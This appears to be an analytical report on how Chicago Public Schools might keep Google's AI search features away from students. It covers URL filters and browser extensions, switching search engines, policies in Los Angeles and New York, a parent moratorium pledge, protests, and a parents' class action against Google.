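CPS could compromise by allowing the summaries and blocking AI Mode. Kordeliski has found that many schools have already stopped students from conversing with Google's AI summary on school devices. AI Mode is fairly simple to block because its web addresses contain "udm=50". Broadcom's *Edge SWG policy to block AI Mode search* gives network administrators a short rule that blocks any Google search address containing that text, though Broadcom says only that the rule should work "as of now".

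Under this compromise, a student could read an AI's answer but not ask it anything further. A ninth grader could still type a homework question into Google and copy the summary.

### Giving up Google Search

CPS could also leave Search off without replacing it. Students using their school accounts would see a message that Search is unavailable. They could still open websites they know, follow links that teachers post in Google Classroom and use any databases their school library subscribes to.

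This would comply with the rule, since students would have neither Gemini nor the AI in Search. But a teacher who assigns a report on the Dust Bowl, for example, would have to collect suitable sources in advance. Students would get less practice finding and comparing sources, even though the policy is meant to protect their thinking skills.

Blocking Google might not keep AI away from students. Those who can't use Google will try other search engines, some of which also show AI answers, and CPS would have to check each one and block those that do. Google says the existing off switch leaves AI Overviews in place, so until the new terms take effect, CPS would also have to block Google's search page.

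### Filtering the results page

CPS has chosen to try a filter first. With the filter on, a student who searched for "mitochondria" would still get the links, but not the AI Overview above them.

A filter can block the AI Overview without blocking the ordinary results because a browser may load the two separately. The browser first requests the ordinary results, then sends a second request to a different address on Google's site for the AI Overview, so that the page doesn't freeze while the AI prepares its answer. Singh (2026), in *Google Search AI Overview*, explains how customers of Netskope, a network security company, can block only the second request. The student gets no notice that anything is missing, because the browser makes that request in the background.

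The filter needs the full web address to tell the two requests apart. Google encrypts its pages, so a filter on the school network must first decrypt the traffic. A browser extension, a small program that runs inside Chrome, can read the page without decrypting the traffic.

Most extensions of this kind let the whole page load and then hide the AI's box, according to *LimitAI* (shalinialisha, 2026), which describes a small extension that works differently. Google still generates the summary, and a student on a slow laptop might see it for a moment before it disappears.

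LimitAI adds "udm=14" to the address of every search before Google builds the page, which automatically sends the student to Google's "Web" tab. Along with the AI, students would lose some useful features of the normal page, such as the fact boxes that Google calls knowledge panels. The developer warns that the method is not guaranteed to work, since Google can change its system at any time.

Wagner spoke of updating the district's existing filters, so CPS may not need to buy anything. If it does, it should have a choice of products, because, as Altavena put it, software companies are "vying to give districts a workaround". CPS has not given a price. Staff time will probably cost more than any software, because someone will have to check the filter for as long as the district uses it.

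If the filter works and covers AI Mode, this approach fits the rule well. Students keep a search engine they know, and teachers don't have to change their lessons. But CPS will have turned on a product that includes generative AI, and only the filter will keep students from using the AI features.

### When Google changes the page

A filter can stop working when Google changes Search, even if the district changes nothing. Singh wrote in January 2026 that blocking the second request, which loads the AI Overview, no longer worked reliably. If that request fails, Google may deliver the overview from another address or with the main results, which the filter can't block without also blocking the links. Singh concluded that Netskope's product could not fully control what Google shows in its results, although Netskope was working on an improvement.

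Browser extensions have similar trouble. xFanatical makes Safe Doc, an extension for schools with a setting that removes AI Overviews, but by March 2026 the setting had stopped working for some schools. On March 25 the company announced a fix that would take one to three business days to reach students' devices (Huang, 2026, *Safe Docs Not blocking AI Overview*). Three weeks later another school reported that the summaries were back. The setting still worked in the company's own tests, and Huang suggested that Google might be gradually introducing a new version of Search.

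A gradual change would be especially hard for Chicago to notice. The AI Overview could return at one high school while the filter still worked at another and on the technology office's own computers. Students who find the summaries helpful have little reason to report them. A week of testing in December can't rule this out, so CPS would need to keep running searches on ordinary student accounts at several schools.

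Google can also put AI elsewhere on the page. In an older help page, Google describes "Organized with AI", a feature that uses generative AI to group results under topics across the whole page. An extension that hid only the box at the top would leave those groups in place.

CPS can make a failure less harmful by planning for it. For example, it could send all student searches to the "Web" tab and use a second filter to catch any summary that still appears. It could also tell teachers whom to contact when they see a summary.

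### Whether Google permits filtering

It is unknown whether Google's condition permits a district to turn on Search and then use a filter to remove the AI from it, because the announcement covers only account settings.

Google might tolerate it. Google offers the "Web" tab to everyone and directs users to it if they want only links, so a school that sends its students there is using a page Google built. Los Angeles also removed AI Overviews about two weeks after the announcement, and Google's terms did not prevent it. But the new terms had not yet taken effect, so the removal shows little about what Google will allow in 2027.

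Google could make filters impractical without forbidding them by delivering the summary and the links together, as Singh found it sometimes does already. Singh attributes this to the way Google now builds its results pages and does not suggest that Google meant to defeat schools' filters, but the effect on a district would be the same whether or not it was intended. CPS could ask Google for a written answer before January, so that the district at least knows whether to put more work into a filter or into finding a replacement.

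### Moving to another search engine

If CPS switched to another company's search engine, students would see an unfamiliar page of links whenever they searched from the browser's address bar. The district would also have to keep Google Search off or blocked, because otherwise students could open Google's site.

CPS can quickly change the default search engine on managed laptops, but choosing a replacement could take much longer. The district would want one that filters out explicit material, gives useful results to both third graders and high school seniors, and either has no AI answers or lets administrators turn them off. The usual approval process can take up to a year and a half, so CPS would need a faster route to have a replacement ready in January.

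A new search engine could also add generative AI later, as Google did when it added AI Overviews to a product that schools had used for years. CPS could protect itself with a contract that guarantees it can turn generative AI off. That would be more dependable than a filter, which works only until Google changes its page.

Wagner's conversations could therefore matter more in the long run than the filter. Filtering is the sensible first step because it disrupts classes least and CPS can undo it in a day. But if the technology office has to repair the filter every few weeks, as xFanatical apparently did in the spring, CPS would be better off with a search engine that gives slightly worse results but comes with a firm promise about AI.

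### Los Angeles and New York City

Los Angeles and New York City, the two larger districts, restricted student use of AI before Google announced its condition. Los Angeles bars it in every grade, as Chicago does, while New York City allows some use in high school.

| | Chicago | Los Angeles | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grades** | All | All | Barred through grade 8; limited use in grades 9–12 |
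| **Length** | No end date | 2026–27 school year, "until further notice" | 2026–27 school year |
| **Exceptions for students** | Approved classroom tools and some pilots | None reported | Assistive technology for disabled students; necessary tools for English learners; high school pilots and career programs |
| **Staff use** | Approved tools | Allowed | Allowed for planning and operations, but not for grading |
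| **AI Overviews** | Filter in testing | Removed in mid-November | No mention in the policy |

Los Angeles administrators revealed their moratorium on September 2, at the first meeting of a school board committee on AI. Until then, students aged 13 and older could use AI tools under supervision after completing a lesson on "digital citizenship", according to Dale (2026). Board members thought this was still the policy. Senior administrators had made the change on their own authority, in the spirit of a June board vote to limit screen time, according to *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026). Board member Nick Melvoin did not object to the moratorium but was uncomfortable that it "didn't really come from the board".

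The rule covers an estimated 378,000 students and applies to the district's laptops and tablets. Lightspeed, the district's web filter, blocks any site or app on a Chromebook that it categorizes as an AI tool. AI Overviews probably remained at first because Google Search is not an AI site in the way ChatGPT is. One Lightspeed customer complained that there was "no reliable way to block the AI summary" with the filter, and the company marked the request as under review, according to Fakes, in *Block Google AI Summary*. The complaint is undated, so Lightspeed may have fixed the problem since. Merod reports only that Los Angeles removes the overviews with a third-party app, which may be Lightspeed.

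Los Angeles has no rule about AI on students' own devices. But if a student logs in to a district profile on a family computer, the software still blocks AI tools, Dale reported. It is unclear whether Chicago's new filter will work the same way. If it runs on the school network, it would remove the summaries only at school, but an extension tied to the student account could also remove them at home.

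In Chicago, as in Los Angeles, administrators, not the board, decided to keep students from using AI. Los Angeles has since given the public a clearer way to influence what happens next. Its board committee has meetings scheduled through April 2027 and is supposed to recommend a policy for the board's approval. Kelly Gonez, who chairs the committee, agrees with the restrictions but does not expect them to last forever.

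New York City Public Schools takes a different approach for older students. It prohibits software with student-facing generative AI from 2K, its program for two-year-olds, through eighth grade. City officials estimated that the ban would affect nearly 600,000 students, about two thirds of the city's total. Every high school student must take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works, what its risks are and how to use it appropriately in school. Under a teacher's supervision, students in career programs may use AI tools that their future work requires.

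New York has also approved five AI products for high school pilots. Any high school may apply, but each student can take part in only one pilot. The city states how long it expects students to use each product per week, such as 15 minutes for Quill and 20 minutes for Edia. Students may use Edia only in class. Both districts plan to consider each school separately, but Chicago has not published comparable limits for the Gemini rollouts it might allow. It could adopt such limits while remaining cautious about chatbots.

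New York's exceptions for disabled students are also clearer than Chicago's, partly because the law requires the city to provide the assistive technology in those students' plans. The school board in Frederick County voted 6–1 in October to restrict student AI use in all grades but also made exceptions for disabled students and for lessons about AI, TechSpot reported.

Google Search poses the same problem for New York as for Chicago. New York's policy does not mention AI Overviews, but it seems to prohibit a search engine that writes answers for a sixth grader. If the city applies its rule literally, it will have to filter Search or replace it for the younger grades. A coalition of students, parents, educators and others is due to recommend future technology policy to the city in April 2027, several months after Google's terms are expected to take effect.

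## What parents, board candidates and the lawsuit demand

CPS administrators have made most of the district's decisions about student AI. The parent group IL-FPS wants the school board to set stricter limits, and it asked candidates in the 2026 election to promise those limits in writing. After Google announced its condition in November, parents protested outside the company's Chicago office. On December 1, parents from eight states sued Google in federal court.

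### What the pledge would change

According to Illinois Families for Public Schools' *NY & LA limit screentime, genAI in schools*, candidates who signed the group's "Pledge to Protect Human-Centered Education" promised to support a three-year moratorium on generative AI in CPS, limits on screen time, a chief privacy officer and a ban on collecting students' biometric data. Chalkbeat reported that the moratorium would cover educators as well as students.

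| | Pledge | CPS in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Students and generative AI** | No use for three years | No direct use, except for approved tools and some pilots; no end date |
| **Staff and generative AI** | No use for three years | Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Copilot and other approved tools |
| **Screen time** | No one-to-one devices before third grade; limits in later grades | Outside the AI rules |
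| **Privacy** | A chief privacy officer | Several departments share responsibility, according to IL-FPS |
| **Biometric data** | No collection, except for accessibility tools for disabled students | Amira records young children reading aloud |

The moratorium would change more for teachers than for students, who already can't open a chatbot at school. Teachers would lose Gemini and Copilot, and could no longer teach lessons in which a class questions a chatbot on the classroom screen. CPS would have to stop its AI pilots and drop the idea of turning on Gemini one school at a time. It might also have to filter AI Overviews out of teachers' searches, since Google's new default applies only to student accounts. It is less clear whether office staff could keep using AI, such as the chatbot CPS built for its transportation department.

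A board moratorium would also be harder to undo than the current block. Administrators can relax the block themselves, but they would have to wait for a moratorium to end or ask the board to vote again.

Chalkbeat described the pledge as eliminating school screen time before third grade, but Axios quoted narrower wording, "a ban on 1:1 digital device use before third grade." A ban on 1:1 use, in which each child works on a separate device, would still let a first-grade teacher show the class a video. It would prevent first graders from practicing reading with Amira on their own tablets, even if CPS found a way to run the program without collecting biometric data.

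Cassie Creswell of IL-FPS told FOX Chicago that generative AI was "experimental technology" and that a moratorium would give the board time to hear from everyone affected and write protective policies. The pledge also cites a 2026 report from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, which concluded that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently outweigh the benefits. Because that finding is about current products, it supports a pause better than a permanent ban. Creswell did not explain why the pause should last three years. If the board adopted the moratorium in early 2027, this year's ninth graders would be seniors when it ended. In New York, a coalition campaigned for two years and won a one-year restriction that applies only through eighth grade.

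### Who signed and who won

Twenty-three of the 45 candidates had signed by September 1. Three days later IL-FPS counted 24 of 46, and the signers included 13 of the 21 members then on the board. IL-FPS and Schools Beyond Screens, another parent group, published a scorecard showing voters where each candidate stood.

Axios reported that most candidates backed by the Chicago Teachers Union had signed by mid-August, as had some without union ties, including Che "Rhymefest" Smith and Jessica Biggs. In November, Smith kept his seat and Biggs became president-elect.

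At least 11 of the 21 winners had signed the pledge, according to Eng. Eleven is the smallest possible majority, so one absence or change of mind could defeat a moratorium if no other members support it. Signers made up about the same share of the winners as they had of the candidates in early September, so the election is weak evidence of what voters think about AI.

Signatures from most of the board don't guarantee a vote. By IL-FPS's count, most of the outgoing board had signed the promise by early September, and Creswell had already asked members to consider restrictions that autumn. The group told supporters that the board "doesn't need to wait" until January. But CPS still had no formal moratorium in November, and nobody appears to have raised one at the committee meeting on December 3. Some members may have meant their promise only for the next term.

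### Objections to the pledge

Victor Henderson, an attorney who ran against Biggs for board president, refused to sign the pledge. He told Axios he worried it would limit students' knowledge of the technology, and said he would insist that CPS "move carefully, transparently, and responsibly".

Creswell told Chalkbeat that it is "perfectly possible to have a low-tech education" and learn everything one needs to know. This is a good answer for reading and mathematics, which schools taught long before chatbots, but it is less convincing as a reply to Henderson, who was talking about knowledge of AI itself. CPS could still use its computer-free lessons during a moratorium, but teachers could no longer demonstrate in class that a chatbot can produce false information.

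Other critics, including some district officials, told Chalkbeat that the pledge would deny educators useful tools. This objection seems stronger, because the experiments that found harm from AI tested people who used it to learn or solve problems themselves. They don't show that students learn less when a teacher plans a lesson with Gemini. Los Angeles and New York let staff keep using AI.

Privacy is the best argument for including staff in a ban. A teacher who asks an AI tool to comment on a class's essays sends students' writing to an outside company, just as a student would. But CPS already bars staff from entering confidential information into tools that lack a privacy agreement, and the board could tighten that rule without banning the tools.

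The moratorium might also take useful software from disabled students and English learners, a concern that former CPS chief executive Janice Jackson has raised about broad bans. In its September summary, IL-FPS exempts accessibility technology from the biometric ban but mentions no exemption from the moratorium. The board could largely solve this problem by copying New York's exemption for assistive technology.

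CPS told FOX Chicago in August that its AI Guidebook was the only Illinois district policy that the state board of education listed as a model. This is a fair reply to the criticism that the district has no serious policy, but it is a weak argument against a moratorium, which the state's guidance also allows.

Some candidates who didn't sign were also cautious about AI but found the pledge too sweeping, according to Chalkbeat's *I pledge disallegiance to AI*. IL-FPS had combined four measures in one pledge, so a candidate who wanted to keep chatbots from children but let second graders use laptops had to accept both restrictions or neither. Some signers, likewise, may care about only one or two of the measures. A narrower proposal, such as a one-year moratorium for students alone, could win votes from board members who refused the pledge.

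### What the new board could do

The new board will set priorities for CPS from January, while superintendent Macquline King's office continues to run the district day to day. According to a Chalkbeat guide (2026), the board decides how to spend the district's money and hires and evaluates the chief executive. It can also overrule administrators, as it did in July, when a narrow majority of the outgoing board voted to rescind hundreds of layoffs that King's office had made.

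Karen Zaccor, who won reelection, told Eng that she was working with IL-FPS, Schools Beyond Screens and other parents' groups on a resolution about generative AI, screen time and privacy. She planned to present the resolution to the board within months. The board must gather public input on proposed policy changes, so a binding moratorium would probably take until at least the spring of 2027, even if members agreed on one in January. Members will also have to consider the AI policy the administration is writing with the Council of the Great City Schools. They could add a moratorium to that policy or decide that the policy makes one unnecessary.

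Kelleher (2026) estimates in *Chicago School Board Election Results* that the teachers union's close allies will hold only eight or nine seats. They will need other members' votes to pass anything. Chalkbeat's *Chicago just voted for its first elected school board* (2026) reports that most of the apparent winners had support from school-choice groups that oppose the union's influence, but it was unclear what alliances these winners would form. The two sides may be able to agree on AI, since Biggs and most union-backed candidates signed the pledge.

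Biggs also campaigned on repairing the district's finances and setting public goals for reading and mathematics from kindergarten through second grade, according to WTTW News' *Meet the 21 Members of Chicago's First-Ever Fully Elected Board of Education* (2026). The pledge would remove Amira from children's individual devices in those grades. She could keep both promises if schools found another way to give young readers the same practice, but that might require more staff.

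A moratorium would probably need only a simple majority. Amending this year's budget takes two thirds of the board, Kelleher reported, which means 14 votes. If CPS has no money set aside for a chief privacy officer, that promise could be harder to keep than one for a moratorium, at least until the next annual budget. The district faced a deficit of more than $700 million in 2026.

A moratorium would limit how the district could respond to Google, although the board has no power over what Google sells. If the district's new filter failed, administrators could currently choose to tolerate AI Overviews, but a strict moratorium would require them to fix the filter or stop using Google Search.

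Board members who replace mayoral appointees will serve two-year terms at first, and the others will serve four-year terms. Chicago will therefore hold another board election in 2028, before a three-year moratorium could end, and the new board could shorten the moratorium. By then, the board should also know how the restrictions in New York and Los Angeles worked out.

### The protest of November 11

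On November 11, IL-FPS protested outside Google's Chicago office with CPS students, parents and school board members, Seminera reported. Their message to the company was "we don't want your Gemini". The protest was part of a national campaign. Organizers advertised the campaign in Four Norms' *No Big Tech Bullies in Our Schools Protest, November 11*, which called for families and educators, rather than technology companies, to shape classrooms.

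The protesters wanted Google to let schools use Search without AI. *Google employees protest AI in schools policy* (Carrillo and Schmitz, 2026) reported that protesters made the same demand outside Google offices in six cities, and that more than 550 Google employees signed a petition for it. Those employees are a small part of Google's workforce, but their support makes it harder to dismiss the demand as coming from people who don't understand the company's products.

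Creswell objected to more than the missing setting, telling Eng it was "fundamentally problematic" that a for-profit company was dictating how technology works in schools, including how safe or "commercially exploitative" it is. An off switch for AI Overviews would meet the protesters' immediate demand, but schools would still depend on Google to keep offering it.

The organizers also criticized CPS in Action Network's *No to Big Tech Bullies in Our Schools*, pointing out that every CPS student's Google account included AI Mode and AI Overviews, although the district had dropped its plan to give high school students the chatbot. They quoted Josh Golin, executive director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, who wanted schools to use Google's announcement as an opportunity to turn off AI. The district's filter plan would partly meet this demand if it also covers AI Mode.

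The organizers also alleged that dozens of CPS-approved apps share student data with AI models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that parents neither knew about this nor had a say in it. Their announcement did not name the apps. The claim about sharing data is plausible, because an app that uses another company's model usually has to send it whatever the student types. This wouldn't necessarily break the district's agreements, which bar companies from training models on users' conversations but allow them to process what users enter. CPS could answer the complaint by publishing which company's model receives student data from each approved product.

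Google did not respond to Eng's questions about the protest. Its terms for Search had not changed by early December.

### The class action against Google

On December 1, parents sued Google LLC, its parent company Alphabet and its AI laboratory, DeepMind Technologies, in federal court in Marshall, Texas. The law firm McKool Smith represents them with three legal organizations that specialize in harm from technology, according to Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026).

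In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of a larger group, and a judge first has to decide whether the group's claims are similar enough to try together. The lawyers say they are acting for millions of American students and parents. They do not mention Chicago in their announcement, and neither they nor the news reports name the eight states. If the court accepted a national class, it would probably include CPS families.

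The parents allege that Google knowingly marketed defective products to schools. They say it built AI into so many parts of its education software that children could hardly avoid it, and that this harmed the children's learning, mental health and privacy. They also accuse Google of using a monopoly in education to coerce schools into accepting AI, citing the November announcement about Search as an example.

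Some of the allegations are much more serious than anything the district has said about AI. The parents claim that Google's products have encouraged children to commit suicide, run away from home and cut off their parents, according to Claims Journal's *Google Sued by Parents Trying to Keep AI Out of Schools* (2026). The court has not ruled on these claims. Parts of the complaint read more like a campaign statement than a legal argument, such as the lawyers' assertion that Google now sees young people as "nothing more than a business opportunity".

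In another case, closer to Chicago's problem, the family of a seventh grader sued Google in early November, alleging that AI Mode had encouraged the girl's suicidal thoughts for months on her school Chromebook, according to Action Network. Claims Journal reports that the family in what appears to be the same case lives in North Carolina. If the family can prove its account, the case would show that a student can come to serious harm through Search on a school device even if the school never provides the Gemini app. CPS has not announced that it blocks AI Mode for its students.

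The parents in the class action want an order to "eliminate" Gemini from Google's education products, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). Claims Journal reports an alternative, under which Google would let schools and parents control whether students interact with AI. The parents are not asking for money.

If a court ordered Google to remove Gemini from its education products altogether, CPS teachers could lose the chatbot the district approved for them, along with Gemini Notebook if the order covered it. IL-FPS might welcome this, since its moratorium covers staff, but the district has shown no sign of wanting it. An order for school control would give CPS a version of Search without AI answers, which it has been trying to create with a filter. An order for parental control would go further, because a family could refuse AI for its child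 even in a district that allowed it.

Google said it would review the claims. It told the Associated Press that it gives schools "control over the technology in their classrooms", including the ability to manage access and set digital curfews. This is a reasonable defense of the Gemini chatbot but not of the AI in Search.

Google's new default may also help it in court, because the company can argue that it isn't forcing AI on anyone. The parents' best reply is probably that schools can't easily do without Search, and that Google knows this. According to the lawsuit, about 80 percent of American classrooms use Chromebooks. Google could also cite the recent dismissal of the publishers' antitrust suits. But the publishers sued over lost business, and a claim that a product endangers children depends much less on whether Search and AI Overviews are one product.

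CPS is not a defendant, so the court cannot order it to change its rules, and the district doesn't have to wait for a judgment before filtering Search. A class action can easily take years. The court could order changes before the case ends, but neither the lawyers' announcement nor the news reports mention a request for this, so the parents are unlikely to win anything that helps Chicago before Google's terms take effect.

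### Calls for a federal investigation

On the day the parents sued, dozens of members of Congress published a letter asking the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Google's AI practices in schools. The signers included Democratic Representatives Greg Casar of Texas, Becca Balint of Vermont and Pramila Jayapal of Washington. They wrote that Google appears to be using its dominance in search to "leap-frog" companies that sell competing AI tutors, by forcing Guided Learning into Google Classroom.

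This argument doesn't quite fit Google's terms, since schools can have Search without Gemini in Classroom. The lawmakers would have a stronger case if they focused on Guided Learning in Search. A school that needs the search engine would also be giving its students Google's tutor, and a competitor would have no equivalent way to reach those students.

Chris Mufarrige, the FTC's head of consumer protection, told senators the same day that the agency was taking Google's use of AI in schools "very, very seriously", but declined to say whether it had opened an investigation. The agency has acted against Google over children before. In 2019, YouTube paid $170 million to federal and state regulators for illegally collecting personal information about children under 13, according to Claims Journal. That case was about privacy, so it is a limited guide to how the FTC might treat a complaint that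 Google has tied AI to Search.

An investigation could lead Google to offer schools Search without AI. But it could also end with a payment or a promise about student data, neither of which would give CPS the setting it wants. Even a quick investigation would probably take many months.

Political criticism has so far produced faster results. Senator Bernie Sanders called Google's condition "extortion", and New York City mayor Zohran Mamdani objected to a corporation being able to "dictate how we teach our children." Eng attributes Google's same-day clarification about the Gemini chatbot to the backlash. Google could solve the district's immediate problem by making a similar change to the AI in Search, and could do so before January without waiting for a court, a federal agency or the Chicago board.
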